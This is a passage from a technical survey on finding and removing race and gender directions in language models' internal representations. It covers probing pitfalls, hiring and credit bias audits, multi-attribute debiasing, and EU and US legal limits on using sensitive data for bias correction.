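Racial bias in models' hiring decisions has changed quickly from one generation to the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on more than 24,000 pairs of applications each. Among OpenAI's models, the one from 2023 favoured White applicants by 2.12 points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and the one from 2026 had no detectable gap. This supports using edits that treat both groups alike, such as moving every applicant's representation to the midpoint between the groups, because they don't require knowing which group the model favours. Steering the 2024 model towards Black applicants, as a correction designed for the 2023 model would do, would have made it more biased.

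A model can represent race internally even when its outcomes are equal across racial groups. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name to Gemma-3 12B. The model approved 27.3% of applications with White names and 27.1% of those with Black names. But the length of the mean difference between the two groups' vectors grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last.

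They describe this as amplification, but the vectors as a whole also get longer from layer to layer, and the difference was about 1% of their length at both layer 24 and layer 46.

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, they added multiples of it to the vectors of 32 approved applications with White names. Adding 40 times the natural difference in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all the approvals into rejections. Pushing rejected applications with Black names in the opposite direction produced few approvals. Qwen2.5-14B showed the reverse asymmetry, with larger effects on applications with Black names.

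Multiplying a 1% change by forty changes the size of the vector by about 40%, far more than any name does. As a placebo, Tripathy and Buckmann used differences between names of the same race, which changed far fewer decisions. But these difference vectors were also much shorter, so the same multiplier produced a smaller change. A fairer comparison would give all the vectors equal length. Tripathy and Buckmann also searched four layers for sparse-autoencoder features that stood for race and found none. This fits the view that race is spread out, although a larger autoencoder might have found some.

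Together, the two studies of Gemma-3 12B strengthen the case for taking these hidden differences seriously. The model treated mortgage applicants equally in one study's prompts, but in the other study it showed a 10-point gap between job candidates once the prompt included text from Meta's careers page. A lender that tests only its current prompt could miss a gap that appears when someone rewrites the prompt.

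Auditing a model for racial bias may require watching a direction other than race, such as expertise. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, built an expertise direction from the mean difference between statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and statements by beginners. They then measured how far a user's stated identity moved three models along it. Gemma-2-2B placed White and Black users higher than Hispanic and Asian users, although the reading level of its answers hardly varied with race. The paper is not entirely consistent here, since one of its captions reports no significant differences by race or gender. On an adapted version of Karvonen and Marks's hiring task, pushing this model towards expertise raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing it the other way lowered the rate to 24.8%. An auditor could therefore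 check whether changing a name moves the model along the expertise direction, even when its decisions stay the same.

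## What a classifier's score says about a direction

In most of the experiments so far, researchers took a high classifier score before an edit as evidence that they had found a direction for the attribute, and a score near chance afterward as evidence that the attribute was gone. Both inferences can be wrong, because a classifier can predict gender well along a direction that the model hardly uses, and it can miss gender because few of the test texts contain any sign of it.

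### Memorised labels

A probe may score well because it has memorised its training examples. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can only succeed at this *control task* by memorising which word has which label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

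Hewitt and Liang (2019) predicted parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on this task and 71.2% accurate on a control task that gave each word a random label, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because it could learn almost any labelling of the words. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 points.

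A gender probe trained on first names carries the same risk. An equivalent control would give each name a random gender. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such controls are unlike real language, where a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The control task always gives "love" the same label, so memorising is the best strategy. The objection matters less for first names, because most have one usual gender.

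Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted the control to a different shortcut. In their data, internal states from early in a chain of reasoning led to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position. So they shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. Their probes beat the shuffled-label controls by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other. For résumés, one could shuffle gender labels among applicants for the same job.

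### Readable but unused

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the property the probe detects. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT uses a property. They removed the property from BERT's vectors with INLP, checked whether BERT got worse at predicting words, and compared any decline with that from removing the same number of random directions.

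A linear probe was 85.1% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. But removing this information barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing information about broad parts of speech lowered it from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was about 0.09, though six cases are too few for a precise estimate.

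The method depends on a clean removal. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated three of these experiments, INLP failed the random-direction control in two, while Mean Projection and LEACE passed it in all three.

Robbani found a similar gap, for demographic groups, between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses. He compared how Mistral-7B represents 169 groups, such as Asian Hindus, with how people in those groups answered surveys. In one of the model's attention heads (the units that copy information between tokens), groups with similar opinions had similar vectors. A probe on this head came 21% to 31% closer to the real survey answers than the model's own predictions did. But swapping the identities in the prompt barely changed those predictions, and the intervention with the clearest effect involved the type of group whose vectors least reflected similarities in opinion.

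### Probes that pick up the task

A probe for gender can also learn something correlated with gender. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove that this can happen even when the probe could predict gender without the correlated information. Their proof covers support vector machines, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples.

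For example, let the first entry of each vector be gender and the second profession, with two women at (1, 1) and (3, −1) and two men at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The gender entry alone separates the groups perfectly, with the nearest people at distance 1 from the boundary. If the probe uses the direction (0.71, 0.71) instead, everyone is at distance 1.41. A support vector machine maximizes the distance to the nearest people, so it weights profession as heavily as gender. This happens because gender and profession agree for the two people nearest the gender-only boundary, although they don't agree overall.

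Projecting out this direction makes a fair classifier unfair. Suppose a profession classifier reads only the second entry. Before the projection, it gives both the woman at (1, 1) and the man at (−3, 1) a score of 1. Afterward, she is at (0, 0) and he is at (−2, 2), so her score is 0 and his is 2.

To test this on real text, Kumar and colleagues needed classifiers they knew were fair. They trained each one on examples with a single value of the attribute, so the attribute could not help it predict the label. One classifier detected whether a tweet mentions another user, and its attribute was the tweet author's gender. The other detected sentiment, and its attribute was the author's race. They then ran INLP on the representations and kept the classifiers frozen. An ideal removal would have changed nothing, but accuracy eventually fell below 60% on both tasks whenever task and attribute were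 correlated in INLP's training data.

Under amnesic probing, such a drop would count as evidence that the classifier had relied on race. The random-direction control doesn't reveal the mistake, because random directions are unlikely to contain much information about the task.

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every probe-based method has this problem. The mean difference avoids it in the example with four people. Women and men there have the same average profession score, so the mean difference is (4, 0), which has no profession component. When the averages differ, the mean difference has a profession component too.

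### High scores from quiet directions

Another source of misleading scores is the part of the representation that hardly varies. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a number by least squares, with or without a penalty on large weights. If we describe the representations by their principal components, the probe's weight on each component is

weight = c / (v + λ/n)

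where c is the component's covariance with the target, v is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, a component with a variance of 0.01 and a covariance of 0.01 gets a weight of 1, while a component with a variance of 10 and a covariance of 2 gets only 0.2. The probe then points mostly along the quiet component, whose small covariance may be an accident of the sample. With λ/n = 1, the weights become 0.01 and 0.18.

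They tested this on Llama-2-7B, using the birth years of 8,000 people. They swapped the components of different people's representations along the probe's direction and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to match. As a reference, they used distributed alignment search, which optimises such swaps directly.

| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error after the swap |
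|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with the best penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 |

Swapping along the most accurate probe's direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. That direction was nearly perpendicular to the one found by distributed alignment search. Part of the probe's accuracy came from overfitting, because it had 4,096 weights to fit 8,000 examples and the researchers scored it on those same examples. But they saw the same pattern in a small artificial model for which they could list every possible input up to a certain length, so sampling error can't fully explain it. The comparison makes the penalised probe look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers chose the penalty that gave the best swaps.

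### Do probing and steering favour the same direction?

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions between the probe and the mean difference δ. Each has the form

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

where Σ is now the covariance within the groups. A small λ gives a direction close to the best linear classifier, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. With Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] and δ = (1, 0), for example, the cosine with the mean difference is 0.78 at λ = 0, 0.93 at λ = 1 and 0.997 at λ = 10.

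The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, mainly on two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. For probing, they measured each direction's AUC on new examples. For steering, they added the direction to the model's vectors and measured how far the output shifted, for instance from negative towards positive words. Adding a direction at greater strength always changes the output more, so they compared directions at strengths that altered the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

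In all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that classified the concept best differed from the direction that worked best for steering. The best probes had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference, but the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference. A check across ten layers gave the same ordering in 59 of 60 cases.

The size of the disagreement depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe steered 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two did 27% to 56% better. When the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering, that gain shrank in one model and vanished in the other two, but the best probe and the best steering direction still differed.

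Near the best probe, the cosine with the mean difference was only 0.25 to 0.46. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports similar cosines, 0.23 to 0.54, between probe weights and contrastive vectors for types of error in medical answers. In that paper, the two kinds of direction classified the errors almost equally well (51.2% and 51.5%, against about 35% for a random control), so accuracy was no help in choosing between them.

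Sadeghi and Becker added directions rather than projecting them out, and neither main concept is demographic. But the cosine between a removed direction and the mean difference determines how much of that difference a projection would leave. If the cosine is c, a fraction √(1 − c²) of the difference's length remains. For cosines of 0.25 to 0.46, that is 97% to 89%, so projecting out one of these probes would hardly bring the two groups' averages closer together, even though the probes classify very well.

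*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes a similar comparison with sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B. The features with the largest weights in a true-or-false probe overlapped by only about 12% with the features that most affected the model's answers. Switching off features that were in both groups flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features in the probe's group alone and 1% for random features. A probe's weights can therefore help narrow the set of candidates, as long as the final selection is based on an intervention.

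### When a probe finds nothing

A low score is just as ambiguous. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) point out that researchers mostly test probes on sentences such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", which all contain an explicit marker of the attribute. In ordinary text, many sentences about a woman contain nothing that identifies her as a woman. Hai and Li call the share of texts that contain a marker the *purity*, α.

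Recall that the AUC is the chance that a random text about one group scores higher than a random text about the other. Let s be the *separation*, the distance between the two groups' marked texts in units of their spread, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The highest AUC that any classifier can reach is then

α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

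The three terms correspond to how many of the two texts, one drawn from each group, have a marker. Both have one with probability α², and a good probe ranks them correctly almost every time if s is large. Only one has a marker with probability 2α(1 − α). The law assumes that unmarked texts lie halfway between the groups, so these two texts are half as far apart as two marked ones. Neither has a marker with probability (1 − α)², and the probe ranks them correctly half the time.

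With a separation of 8, the two values of Φ are almost exactly 1 and 0.998. The best AUC is therefore about 1.0 at a purity of 1. It falls to 0.75 (0.09 + 0.42 × 0.998 + 0.245) at a purity of 0.3 and to 0.59 (0.01 + 0.18 × 0.998 + 0.405) at 0.1, although the model and its representation of gender are the same in all three cases.

Hai and Li tested the law on BERT, Qwen2.5-7B and four sizes of GPT-2, with gender, race, religion and age as attributes. They filled sentence templates with either markers such as "man" and "woman" or neutral words such as "person", and labelled the neutral sentences at random. At a purity of 1, the AUC was 1.000 for all 24 pairs of model and attribute, although the separation ranged from 8 to 40. At a purity of 0.3, with 300 sentences, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.73. The law predicts a maximum of about 0.755, and a probe trained on so few sentences should fall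 somewhat short of that. Over the full range of purities, the typical prediction error was 0.015.

#### The detectability threshold

On a small test set, chance can move the AUC of a useless probe away from 0.5. With n texts, half from each group, the standard deviation of that AUC is about 1/√(3n), or 0.033 for 300 texts. If an auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real signal, the best possible AUC must exceed 0.5 by about 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.083 for 300 texts. With a separation of 8, that requires a purity of almost 9%. Below this threshold, the auditor can't tell from a failed probe whether the attribute is absent or the test was too small.

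Hai and Li also give a shorter formula, in which the threshold is about 2.05 × 2.5/(s√n). It holds only for small separations, and here it would give about 4%, less than half the correct value. Even the full calculation is optimistic, because it assumes the best possible probe. On artificial data, trained probes needed a purity 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical threshold to have an even chance of detection.

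A more complex probe doesn't solve the problem, because the law limits every classifier. With 300 texts, small neural networks usually did slightly worse than linear probes, but that result is for unedited representations, not for those left by linear erasure.

#### Unmarked text is not neutral

The law also assumes that unmarked texts contain no information about the group. Hai and Li checked this with 160 unmarked sentences about people in professions that are mostly male or mostly female in US labour statistics. A gender probe trained only on sentences with explicit markers separated the two kinds of profession with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87. New probes trained on the unmarked sentences reached an AUC of 1.000 in every model.

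Counting markers therefore underestimates how much information ordinary text contains. When the researchers made the labels of unmarked sentences agree with the stereotype 75% of the time, the AUC at very low purity stayed at 0.64 to 0.69 instead of falling to 0.5. A gender direction built from explicit markers also already includes part of the stereotype about jobs.

### Before using a direction

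These results justify four checks. Each one addresses a failure that a high or low score can hide.

**Data from another source.** A probe that has learned a writing style, template or topic should do worse on texts from another source. Hai and Li trained a gender probe on sentences where gender was correlated with whether the sentence described a profession or a trait, then tested it on balanced sentences. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.8, the AUC fell from 0.699 to 0.615, though with only one sample per setting, the intermediate values were noisy. At a purity of 1, the same flaw did not show. New texts should also vary the prompt's layout, since some race subspaces failed when sentences became lists. When the attribute and the task are associated, the score should be reported separately for each task label.

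Intervening on the representation along the direction should change the decision. Emneby and colleagues tested this by swapping the component along the direction between two people's representations, which avoids pushing vectors to extreme values. Kumar and colleagues add a test for removal methods, applying them to a classifier known not to use the attribute. If the classifier's decisions change, the method is removing something else.

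An edit can change a model's behaviour simply by disturbing it. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards a third concept, "unknown", on questions that the models had answered wrongly but sometimes answered correctly. This steering corrected between 3% and 11% of the answers, but random directions corrected a similar share, 6% to 9%. On uncertain wrong answers, the same steering raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 for random directions. The comparison is fair only if both edits disturb unrelated text equally.

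**A sample-size calculation.** Before treating a failed probe as good news, an auditor should estimate the purity of the test texts and work out how many are needed. If A is the best AUC under the purity law, the minimum is about

n = 2.5² / (3(A − 0.5)²)

for the error rates used above. With a separation of 8, this gives:

| Share of texts with a marker | Best possible AUC | Minimum number of test texts |
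|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.75 | 32 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 230 |
| 5% | 0.55 | 880 |
| 2% | 0.52 | 5,300 |

These test texts are in addition to the ones used to train the probe. Hai and Li recommend roughly doubling the number of test texts when the score comes from cross-validation, because the results vary more by chance. Repeating the cross-validation with new random splits doesn't replace additional texts. When Hai and Li treated five such repeats as independent, their statistical test detected a signal in 22% to 37% of datasets that contained none.

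## How the list of attributes is decided

All the checks described so far start with an attribute that has already been chosen. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose gender. Most later experiments also used gender, or used whatever labels their datasets contained, such as gender and race in the studies of US census records. Anyone debiasing a real system has to decide which attributes to include, how to group people into categories, and what counts as evidence that someone belongs to a category.

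### From one axis to several groups

Removing a direction built from two categories can single out the people who belong to neither. Suppose the average representation is (1, 0) for women, (−1, 0) for men and (0, 1) for non-binary people. Projecting out the difference between women and men sets the first entry to zero, which moves the averages for both groups to (0, 0) and leaves the average for non-binary people at (0, 1). Non-binary people are then the only group a linear classifier can still identify.

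*Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (Manzini, Lim and colleagues, 2019) extended hard debiasing to attributes with more than two categories. Each set of seed words has one word per category, such as "church", "synagogue" and "mosque". As with pairs, the method subtracts each set's average from its words and computes principal components, but it keeps the first k components instead of only the first. A single set of three words can supply at most two directions, because subtracting the average leaves at most two dimensions.

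They trained word2vec on about 56 million sentences by Reddit users in the United States. They measured bias as the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between group words and stereotype words, so a value of 1 means no association on average.

| Attribute | Original | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

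All the scores moved towards 1, but this measure can hide differences between groups. If "muslim" has a cosine of 0.2 with "violent" and "christian" has a cosine of −0.2, their cosine distances average 1. Manzini and colleagues also repeated Gonen and Goldberg's test of neighbouring words and found that words with similar biases still clustered together. Removing more components weakened the clustering.

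### Combinations of attributes

Some stereotypes apply only to a combination of attributes. *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (Cheng, Kim and Liu, 2022) gives the example of "hair weaves", which people associate with African American women but not with women or African Americans in general.

Treating gender and race separately can miss such a combination completely. Suppose Black women and white men average 1 on some entry, while white women and Black men average −1. If the four groups are equally large, women and men both average 0, and so do Black and white people. LEACE would change nothing when applied to gender or to race, even though the entry separates Black women from white women.

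One remedy is to treat every combination as a separate category. Four groups then need at most three directions, but three races, two genders and five age bands make 30 groups and need up to 29. The groups also become small. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that standard audits often report noise in small combined groups as violations. Small groups make estimates of directions noisy too. In the earlier example with 10,000 people, the squared length of the mean difference that remains on new data after erasure rises from 0.31 to about 2.4 if one group makes up only a thirtieth of the people.

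The method of Cheng and colleagues, JoSEC, needs no word lists for the combined groups. It starts from the principal components v_ik of each attribute's subspace, where i is the attribute and k the component, and finds the unit vector u that maximises

Σᵢ Σₖ (u·v_ik)²

JoSEC removes only the direction closest to all the subspaces for the separate attributes, on the hypothesis that bias against combined groups lies where those subspaces intersect.

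The evidence for the hypothesis is weak. Cheng and colleagues reduced the subspaces to three dimensions, plotted pairs of them as planes, and found that the planes met in a common direction. But any two different planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space meet in a line. They then built a reference direction from names typical of the combined groups. JoSEC's direction was closer to this reference than the gender or race subspace was, but most of the cosines were close to zero, which they attribute partly to the small word lists.

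JoSEC also can't remove associations that lie outside the span of the components it uses to compute u, because u always lies in that span. For example, it can't remove the link between "hair weaves" and Black women if that link lies outside the gender and race subspaces.

### Grounds for including an attribute

One advantage of using a law's list of protected attributes is that legislators chose it and courts enforce it, but the lists differ between laws. According to Weber and colleagues, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race, gender, national origin, religion, age, marital status and receipt of public assistance. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which governs employment, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin.

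Legal lists also miss groups that cut across the listed categories. In 2019, customers complained on Twitter that a credit card from Apple and Goldman Sachs gave women lower limits. Weber and colleagues speculate that the bank looked at personal income and ignored household income, which would penalise homemakers. A model can penalise homemakers even if it treats women as a whole the same as men, and no law they describe protects homemakers as such.

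That complaint is also a reason to listen to the people a model affects, because the policy had already passed the bank's internal checks. But applicants rarely see how a model treats anyone else. *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026) similarly argues that plaintiffs can't challenge what they can't see. A list based on complaints would therefore favour groups whose members can compare their outcomes and get public attention.

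Researchers often choose attributes for which data are already available. Manzini and colleagues used only American posts because their word lists came from earlier research on stereotypes in the United States, and they warn that the lists may not suit other countries. Cheng and colleagues tested combinations of race and gender because word lists for other combinations hardly exist. Starting with attributes that have labels or seed words is reasonable, since nobody can compute or test a direction without them, but it keeps groups that earlier researchers overlooked off the list.

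When labels are missing, people may also estimate them. US banks generally may not collect an applicant's race, although mortgage applicants can volunteer it. The consumer finance regulator has therefore published a method for estimating race from surname and address. Weber and colleagues call this a "strange policy framework" because it hides the attribute from banks and then has them reconstruct it. A direction learned from such estimates would partly reflect surnames and neighbourhoods.

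Another criterion is whether the attribute is relevant to the task. An applicant's sex should not affect a decision about an office job, but a patient's sex can affect a diagnosis. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) tested models on medical exam questions and discarded questions where the patient's biological sex could change the clinical outcome. A projection applied to a shared representation removes the attribute for every question, including those where it is relevant.

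An attribute can also improve predictions without being a legitimate reason for a decision. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a law review article, describes a model that accurately predicts more defaults among Black borrowers because labour market discrimination has lowered their incomes. The data can show that race is predictive here, but not whether a lender should use it.

### Auditing a model before editing it

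A model may be able to infer an attribute without using it, in which case removing the attribute risks damage for no benefit. Cyberey and colleagues propose a test of whether decisions depend on an attribute. Their audit is *white-box*, meaning that the auditor can change the model's internal vectors. A *black-box* auditor can only change the prompt and compare the answers. The audit has six steps:

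1. Describe the setting, such as a bank that asks a model whether loan applicants are good or bad credit risks.
2. State how decisions should relate to each concept. For example, they should not depend on gender but should depend on credit history.
3. Write test prompts for the task, and remove or neutralise any explicit mention of the attribute.
4. Compute a vector for the attribute from a separate set of texts.
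5. Run the test prompts while moving the model's internal vectors along that vector, both ways.
6. Compare the average effect on decisions with a threshold for what counts as negligible.

Step 4 uses a variant of the mean difference. It subtracts the average vector of neutral texts from each text's internal vector, then weights the text by how much more probability the model assigns to one group's words than to the other's. The result therefore reflects the model's associations rather than human labels. The researchers select a single layer and scale the vector v so that multiplying it by values from −1 to 1 covers the range they observed in a validation set.

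In step 5, the audit replaces each internal vector h with

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv, where ρ = (h − h₀)·v̂

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1 and h₀ is the average for neutral texts. The first two terms move every applicant to the same neutral point along v, much as Karvonen and Marks's edit moves everyone to the midpoint. The last term adds a chosen amount of the attribute. The audit repeats this for 11 values of λ from −1 to 1 and fits a straight line to the model's outputs. The slope is the model's *sensitivity*.

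The researchers audited open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, some specialised in law, finance or medicine. On university admissions and the medical questions, most models showed differences of less than one point in both white-box and black-box audits. By this criterion, the case for listing race and gender for those tasks would be weak.

In credit scoring, the two kinds of audit gave conflicting results. The table shows gender effects in points, and a negative number means the model rated women as bad risks less often than men. In the middle column, the prompt indicated gender only through a name that is almost exclusively female or male.

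| Model | Gender stated in the prompt | Strongly gendered names | White-box audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

An auditor who only stated the applicant's gender would have found little bias in Llama and bias in the opposite direction in the finance model. Testing with names gives the same sign as the white-box result in all four models, which is good evidence that the audit detects a real dependence, but the effect sizes match only for the most extreme names. With all names that belong to one sex at least 90% of the time, Llama's score shrinks from −4.26 to −1.26, so the white-box score is closer to a worst case than to the effect on a typical applicant.

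The white-box edit, which moves the vectors, had little effect on the influence of other inputs. Cyberey and colleagues calculated the share of variation in credit decisions explained by each of these inputs, such as credit history or length of employment. For the five most influential inputs in each model, the edit changed this share by at most 0.01, while adding names changed it by up to 0.07.

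A low sensitivity doesn't prove that a model ignores the attribute. If moving an applicant towards either end of the attribute's range raises the predicted risk equally, as with an output of λ², the fitted line is flat. Effects on different applicants can also cancel out in the average. A pass applies only to the prompts in the test. The audit also needs a vector for the attribute first, so it can't reveal an attribute that nobody thought to test.

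### What "race" means depends on the proxy

Researchers have computed race directions from very different evidence.

| Study | Categories | Evidence of race |
|---|---|---|
| Manzini and colleagues | African American, Caucasian, Asian | Words for groups in Reddit posts |
| Nguyen and Tan | White, Black, Latino, Asian | First names |
| Karvonen and Marks | Black, White | Synthetic decision scenarios |
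| Hu and colleagues | Black, White, Asian | Stated race, or language and country, in hospital notes |
| Cyberey and colleagues | Black, White | Dialect |

Cyberey and colleagues concede that using two categories each for race and gender "grossly" oversimplifies both, and say they did so because of the available data and the need for a single axis. They derived their race vector from pairs of texts with the same content, one in African American Language and the other in the English most common among white Americans. They tested the vector on a fictional trial in which the only evidence is a statement by the defendant in one of the two dialects.

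They then checked the result in two ways. They stated the defendant's race in the prompt, and they computed a second vector from essays in which people wrote either as themselves or as someone of another race. The table shows the effect on conviction rates in percentage points, where a positive number means more convictions for Black defendants.

| Model | Dialect of the statement | Race stated in the prompt | Dialect vector | Essay vector |
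|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B (law) | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

The researchers emphasise that the two vectors always give the same sign, while the two black-box tests do not. But the vector results conflict with the most direct test. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted Black defendants less often, whereas moving the internal vectors towards "Black" increased convictions. The models may have learned to convict less often when the prompt contains the word "Black", but still convict more often when the defendant's speech is associated with Black people. Cyberey and colleagues suggest another reason is that the models often assigned a sentence in dialect to a different group from the one it was labelled with.

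No single number measures racial bias in these models. Someone who relied on stated race would conclude that the models favour Black defendants, and might add a correction that increases convictions among people who speak the dialect.

The two vectors also overlap only partly, with cosines of 0.84, 0.68 and 0.70 in the three general models. Projecting out the dialect vector would therefore leave between 54% and 73% of the essay vector's length. In the legal model, the vectors come from different layers, so their cosine is hard to interpret. The dialect vector may also include informality, since some of its texts are tweets.

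It would be more accurate to name a direction after its evidence, as in "the dialect direction". The evidence should also match the inputs the system will receive in use. In résumés, it is mostly names, colleges and organisations, while in transcripts it is dialect.

### Sensitive data in European law

To find a direction for an attribute, a developer usually needs data about that attribute, and the law may restrict such data. European data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, political opinions, trade-union membership, health and sexual orientation (see the notes to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*). Gender and age are not special categories. A European developer therefore needs a special legal basis to label people by race, but only an ordinary one to label them by gender.

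Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act used to provide such a basis for correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of all other AI systems. The change has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the main duties for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028, but the recitals say developers may use the permission earlier to prepare.

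The permission is narrow. Using the data must be strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, and all of these conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use and access, and protects the data with measures such as pseudonyms.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
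- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The first condition affects the choice of method. A developer who can use synthetic texts, as Karvonen and Marks did, will struggle to show that real people's data are necessary. A developer using TC-LEACE has a stronger case, because the method needs the attribute and the true task label for the same people.

The duty to delete the labelled data makes later checks harder, because a direction computed for one version of a model may not fit the next, and the data may be gone by then. Article 4a doesn't specify whether the direction, which is an average over people's data, must also be deleted.

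These rules may change again. On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed on their position on a separate bill that would make it easier to train AI on personal data, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

### Correcting a model under US law

In the United States, using a sensitive attribute to correct a model's bias may be illegal. *Stretching Human Laws* (2022) describes the dilemma for employers. Hiding race from a model seems to comply with Title VII but doesn't stop the model from using proxies for race. Letting the model use race to reduce bias works better but appears to violate the law.

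Title VII forbids *disparate treatment*, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Since a 1971 Supreme Court decision, it has also prohibited *disparate impact*, where a neutral rule disadvantages a group without being necessary for the job. An employer that tries to avoid one can end up committing the other. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

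The Justice Department has since taken a much stricter position. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion of 9 June, argues that disparate impact should create liability only where it indicates likely intentional discrimination. It also argues that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. Under this reasoning, an employer who installs a projection to hire more Black applicants would be at risk, even though the same formula applies to everyone. But Djuric (2026) points out in *US federal* that the opinion is not binding and does not protect employers from lawsuits.

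*Race-Aware Algorithms*, by contrast, begins with whether a given step discriminates at all. Employers already collect data on race and try to attract more diverse applicants, and courts have accepted such practices. The article also argues that there is no single correct model for a task. Several models can be equally accurate and still disagree about individuals, so a rejected applicant isn't necessarily entitled to the result the uncorrected model would have given. Whether a step discriminates depends on when and how the developer uses race, and using it to score new applicants raises the hardest questions.

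Projection uses race only to compute the direction. It then applies the same operation to every applicant without knowing anyone's race, which puts it on the safer side of that distinction. The purpose may still matter. Suppose a developer finds that changing only the name on a résumé changes the decision. The developer can defend an edit that stops this as ending unequal treatment, which Title VII requires. Adjusting the edit until both groups have equal hiring rates looks more like pursuing a racial balance. How courts would judge either case is uncertain, but this difference in purpose is a reason to measure not only the gap in acceptance rates but also how often a name changes a decision, as Nguyen and Tan do.

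Lending law has moved in the same direction. The federal rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act stopped recognising disparate impact on 21 July 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The Fair Housing Act and some state laws still recognise it, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes, so mortgage lenders still have a legal reason to test for it. The June opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing their hiring tools for unintentional bias, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports. An employer who stops testing also loses the evidence about which attributes affect its decisions.

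### Removing stereotypes without naming groups

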